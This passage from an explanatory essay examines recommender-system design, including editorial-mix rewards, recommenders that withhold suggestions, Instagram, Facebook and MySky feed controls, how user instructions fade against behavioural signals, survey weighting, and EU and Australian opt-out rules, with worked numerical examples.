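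Suppose crime makes up 40% of recommendations and the editor wants 20%, while politics makes up 20% and the editor wants 30%. Crime articles then get a multiplier of 0.5 and politics articles 1.5. A crime story with a 6% click probability scores 0.03, while a politics story with a 3% click probability scores 0.045 and moves ahead. Another setting controls how closely the final ranking follows these scores.

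A test of NAILS on logs from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet used the mix of articles that editors had made available as the editorial target. Moving towards this target slightly improved click prediction, while moving towards equal shares for all categories generally worsened it. When each reader was shown the highest-scoring articles, NAILS reduced the average distance between a reader's list and the editorial target by at most 10%, compared with 87% for an older method that pursues the target directly. Across all readers combined, however, NAILS came closer to the target than the older method did.

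A newspaper's reward formula can use clicks to measure what a reader wants within each category and add the publisher's judgment about the mix of categories. Critics could call this paternalistic, but readers know who edits their newspaper and can choose another one. The same formula would be harder to defend on a platform that dominates public debate.

### Recommenders that hold back

Most alternatives to engagement rewards still fill every recommendation slot. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes that a service recommending places to go should sometimes recommend nothing. It defines the net utility of an outing as the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there, and gives two possible tests for a suggestion. The first requires a high enough probability that net utility won't be negative. The second requires expected regret, the shortfall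 compared with the best alternative, to stay below a limit.

In an invented example, a visitor to a restaurant across town has a 60% chance of an evening worth 10 and a 40% chance of one worth 2. Subtracting 5 for the trip leaves a net utility of 5 or −3, which averages 1.8. A service that required only a 50% chance of breaking even would recommend the restaurant, but one that required 80% would not.

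Now suppose a nearby café is certain to give a net utility of 3. If the restaurant is good, the visitor has no regret. If it is bad, she is 6 worse off than at the café, so her expected regret is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. A service that limits expected regret to 2 would not recommend the restaurant.

The formula for the second test uses the best of all available activities as its baseline, including activities at places the person has never heard of. This is stricter than the test the paper describes, which is a comparison with what she would have found alone. A service could therefore withhold a useful suggestion because a perfect chooser would have done better.

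The tests used only simulated travellers, because nobody can observe how a person's evening would have gone without the recommendation. Allowing the service to withhold a recommendation removes the assumption that some recommendation is always better than none. That assumption also fails for the student with an exam in the morning. But the service still has to estimate the benefit, often from past behaviour, and a company that earns money from each visit has little reason to set a strict threshold.

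### Instagram's and Facebook's controls

Instagram's Your Algorithm shows people a list of topics the app has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove entries. It began with short videos in December 2025 and spread to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026 (Сизов, 2026, *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*). Facebook introduced its own version on 13 October 2026. Facebook users can now change their interests by prompting a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). They can also mark a post as "Interested" or "Not interested" and answer follow-up questions about it.

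*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind these lists. A language model proposes interests, and the system drops those with fewer than three supporting events in the person's history. When 393 users rated 7,261 listed interests, they judged about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from things they had viewed without interest, and 29% had been temporary. Viewing without interest therefore accounted for about 5% of all listed interests, even after the system had dropped the weakly supported ones.

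If someone adds painting as an interest, the system searches for painting videos, raises their scores for a time and may reserve places for them near the top. On average, people received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had added. In a randomised test, removing these three measures lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. The search accounted for 13.7 of those points, the reserved places for 11.1 and the higher scores for 8.7. A control that only reordered videos the system had already picked would have done much less.

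The table shows how people with at least one added interest responded to videos that matched those interests.

| | Compared with other recommendations | Compared with videos found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 11.55% against 9.90% | 1.9 times the rate |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points more | 8.4 percentage points fewer |
| Time spent per video shown | 10% less | 26% more |

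People liked more of the videos they had asked for but spent less time on them than on Instagram's other choices. A company would conclude that users were bad at choosing for themselves if it ranked by dwell time, but good at it if it ranked by likes. The comparison isn't randomised. Viewing could also be shorter because Instagram has less information about a person's taste in a topic they have just added, and because some matches were off topic (about 13%, according to an independent check).

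These controls let people correct the app's inferences, but they assume that people can reach and operate them and can express what they want as topics. Someone who wants the same topics with less shouting, or fewer videos after midnight, has to ask the chatbot, which may not interpret the request correctly.

### MySky on Bluesky

MySky, a third-party feed for the social network Bluesky, lets users adjust how it selects and ranks posts. They choose where posts come from, such as accounts they follow or posts those accounts liked, and use sliders to balance predicted engagement against a constructiveness score. More than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026).

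The score rises with signs of reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and falls with generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. Suppose, in a simplified version, that a slider s runs from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − s) × engagement + s × constructiveness

The slider sets s, the weight on constructiveness, and engagement gets the remaining weight, 1 − s. If a provocative post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and a thoughtful one scores 0.5 and 0.7, the thoughtful post ranks first only when s is above 0.375. The slider lets each user choose this weighting, while on X engineers choose it for everyone.

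MySky builds on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which researchers tested alternative rankings on nearly 10,000 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. One of the strongest approaches, which promoted posts that appealed across divides and demoted toxic ones, reduced hostility towards political opponents. That gives MySky's approach some experimental support, but the challenge tested other feeds, and people who seek out a constructive feed may differ from the participants.

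Users choose how much weight to give constructiveness, but the people who built the classifiers define it. MySky's makers say that anger can be constructive, but a classifier that penalises moral outrage may demote a justified complaint, and the person reading the feed would have no way of noticing.

### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Suppose a user removes celebrity gossip from her list of topics and, a week later, watches a gossip video to the end. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) argues that if the system treats her instruction as one more signal, she can't be sure when the instruction will stop working. Trattner's own example is someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results, and then can't get the subject out of the feed.

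When Facebook introduced its "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons in 2022, Meta noted that some people liked a post and then asked to see fewer posts like it. A year later, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta said that pressing the buttons on a Reel would "temporarily" raise or lower that Reel's ranking score.

Predictions based on behaviour can override a user's stated request, as an invented example shows. Suppose the lowest-scoring post in a user's feed scores 0.20 and a disaster video scores 0.30. She asks to see fewer such videos, and the system subtracts 0.16, so the video scores 0.14 and stays out of her feed. If the subtraction halves every month, the video scores 0.22 after one month and returns. If she looks up a flood near her parents' home and watches the report, her predicted interest might rise to 0.38, which would bring the disaster videos back at once, even with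 the full 0.16 subtracted.

Instagram now stores the topics users add or remove separately from its inferences and gives them precedence until the user changes them. This keeps a removed topic from returning to the list, but the list is only one of the recommender's inputs, and the others are still updated from behaviour. Guo and colleagues report that demoting items similar to a removed interest, in addition to the existing filter, reduced same-day reappearances by 11.8%, leaving nearly nine tenths of them. Trattner reports that Facebook combines written instructions with its existing signals. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that added interests also get their extra weight only for a limited period.

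There are good reasons to give the instruction priority over her viewing. She gave it on purpose and its meaning is fairly clear, while she could have watched a video for many reasons. In the two-selves model, the instruction comes from the self whose preferences count. But people forget old instructions, so a removal from three years ago may be worse evidence of what she wants now than last month's viewing. Some instructions also express an ideal that the person doesn't really want to live by.

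Trattner proposes making the duration part of the request. A month-long pause should last a month even if the user reads a related article, and an exclusion should last until the user lifts it, while the system could keep adapting its response to a vaguer request to see less. This seems right because it lets people say how binding they want an instruction to be. Outsiders could also test the control by checking whether an excluded topic came back before the user lifted the exclusion.

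### Who answers surveys and who uses controls

Surveys and controls can correct for the influence of heavy users only if other people use them. Facebook picks viewing sessions at random for its survey, so someone with 30 sessions a week is 30 times as likely to see the question as someone with one. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) surveyed thousands of Americans who had been active on a video platform in the previous week about interests that a language model had inferred. Of these, 71% strongly wanted more videos on the inferred topic, but the survey left out people who had stopped using the platform.

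Meta weights its survey responses to correct for who receives the question and who answers it. Suppose Facebook shows a question to 500 frequent and 500 occasional users, and 50 of the frequent users (10%) and 10 of the occasional users (2%) reply. If 40 of the frequent respondents and 4 of the occasional respondents are satisfied, the raw satisfaction rate is 44/60, or 73%. Weighting each answer by one over its group's response rate gives (0.8 + 0.4)/2, or 60%.

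The correction works if the occasional users who answered resemble those who didn't. If the most annoyed people close the app when a survey appears, even 60% is too high. The method also can't help when nobody in a group answers, perhaps because the survey doesn't work with screen readers. Meta says it still has problems to solve, including bias in who receives and answers the survey and poor service for people with little recorded activity.

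Fewer people use controls. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users used controls other than following accounts. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Some platforms have increased use, in one case as much as tenfold, by prompting people or putting the control on every post. Some people may find it easier to write a request to a chatbot than to use a menu, but workshop participants doubted that users who wouldn't tap a button would type full sentences.

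The default setting can matter more than the design of the control. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, compared two ways of offering to hide the number of likes on posts. When hiding was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on. When it was on by default, 35% left it on, almost 50 times the share. The other 65% turned it off, so people will use a control when they care enough about the result.

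The few people who use controls also affect what everyone else sees. On Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when Facebook trained a model on such signals in 2022 and used it in ranking, answers to the "worth your time" survey improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory posts became 8% to 10% less common. Using these signals also gives influence to people who block and report strategically, so some platforms cap the signals' effect.

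### Legal rules on opt-outs

As Trattner explains, Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Neither article creates a general right to a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend complete, permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it judges whether a platform has met its duties to children.

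A feed without profiling can still use engagement as its reward. For example, a list of the week's most-watched videos needs no information about the person looking at it, but heavy users have a large influence on its order. People who use Article 38 to opt out of recommendations based on their own behaviour may therefore get a feed ranked by what other people watch.

The European Commission's addictive-design cases concern products' default design. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable some of these features over time, introduce effective breaks and change the recommender. TikTok could respond before any final decision. In May 2024 the Commission had opened an investigation that covered,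 among other things, whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. A planned Digital Fairness Act, still in preparation in November 2026, may add rules on unfair personalisation.

Constantin reports that Australia's draft Digital Duty of Care bill, on which the government was consulting in September 2026, would make platforms prompt people to turn ranking off. If prompts work as well as they did for the platform at the workshop, many more people would turn it off than under the European rule, which lets a company leave the option in a menu.

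Users who switch to an unranked feed may lose quality ranking along with engagement ranking. When Facebook and Instagram tested roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources that people saw rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ranked feeds had included quality scores as well as predictions of clicks. A law could avoid this tradeoff by requiring a choice of rankings, as MySky offers, instead of a choice between the company's ranking and none.

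People who never opt out keep the same feed with the same reward. The feed may drift slightly further from what some of them want, because those who leave it also stop supplying data about how they respond to it. In the earlier example, 500 users reply to 30% of heated arguments and 500 reply to 5%. If a tenth of the second group opts out, the average reply rate among the remaining users rises from 17.5% to 18.2%, and a model trained on their data will rate arguments a little more highly.

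An opt-out could also help users who stay on the default feed, if the company improved that feed to stop people from leaving. Its incentive to do so depends on how many people leave and whether it loses money when they do, and a company can easily ignore an opt-out rate of 1% or 2%. To help the users who stay directly, a legal change has to alter the default feed itself, which is the aim of the TikTok case.
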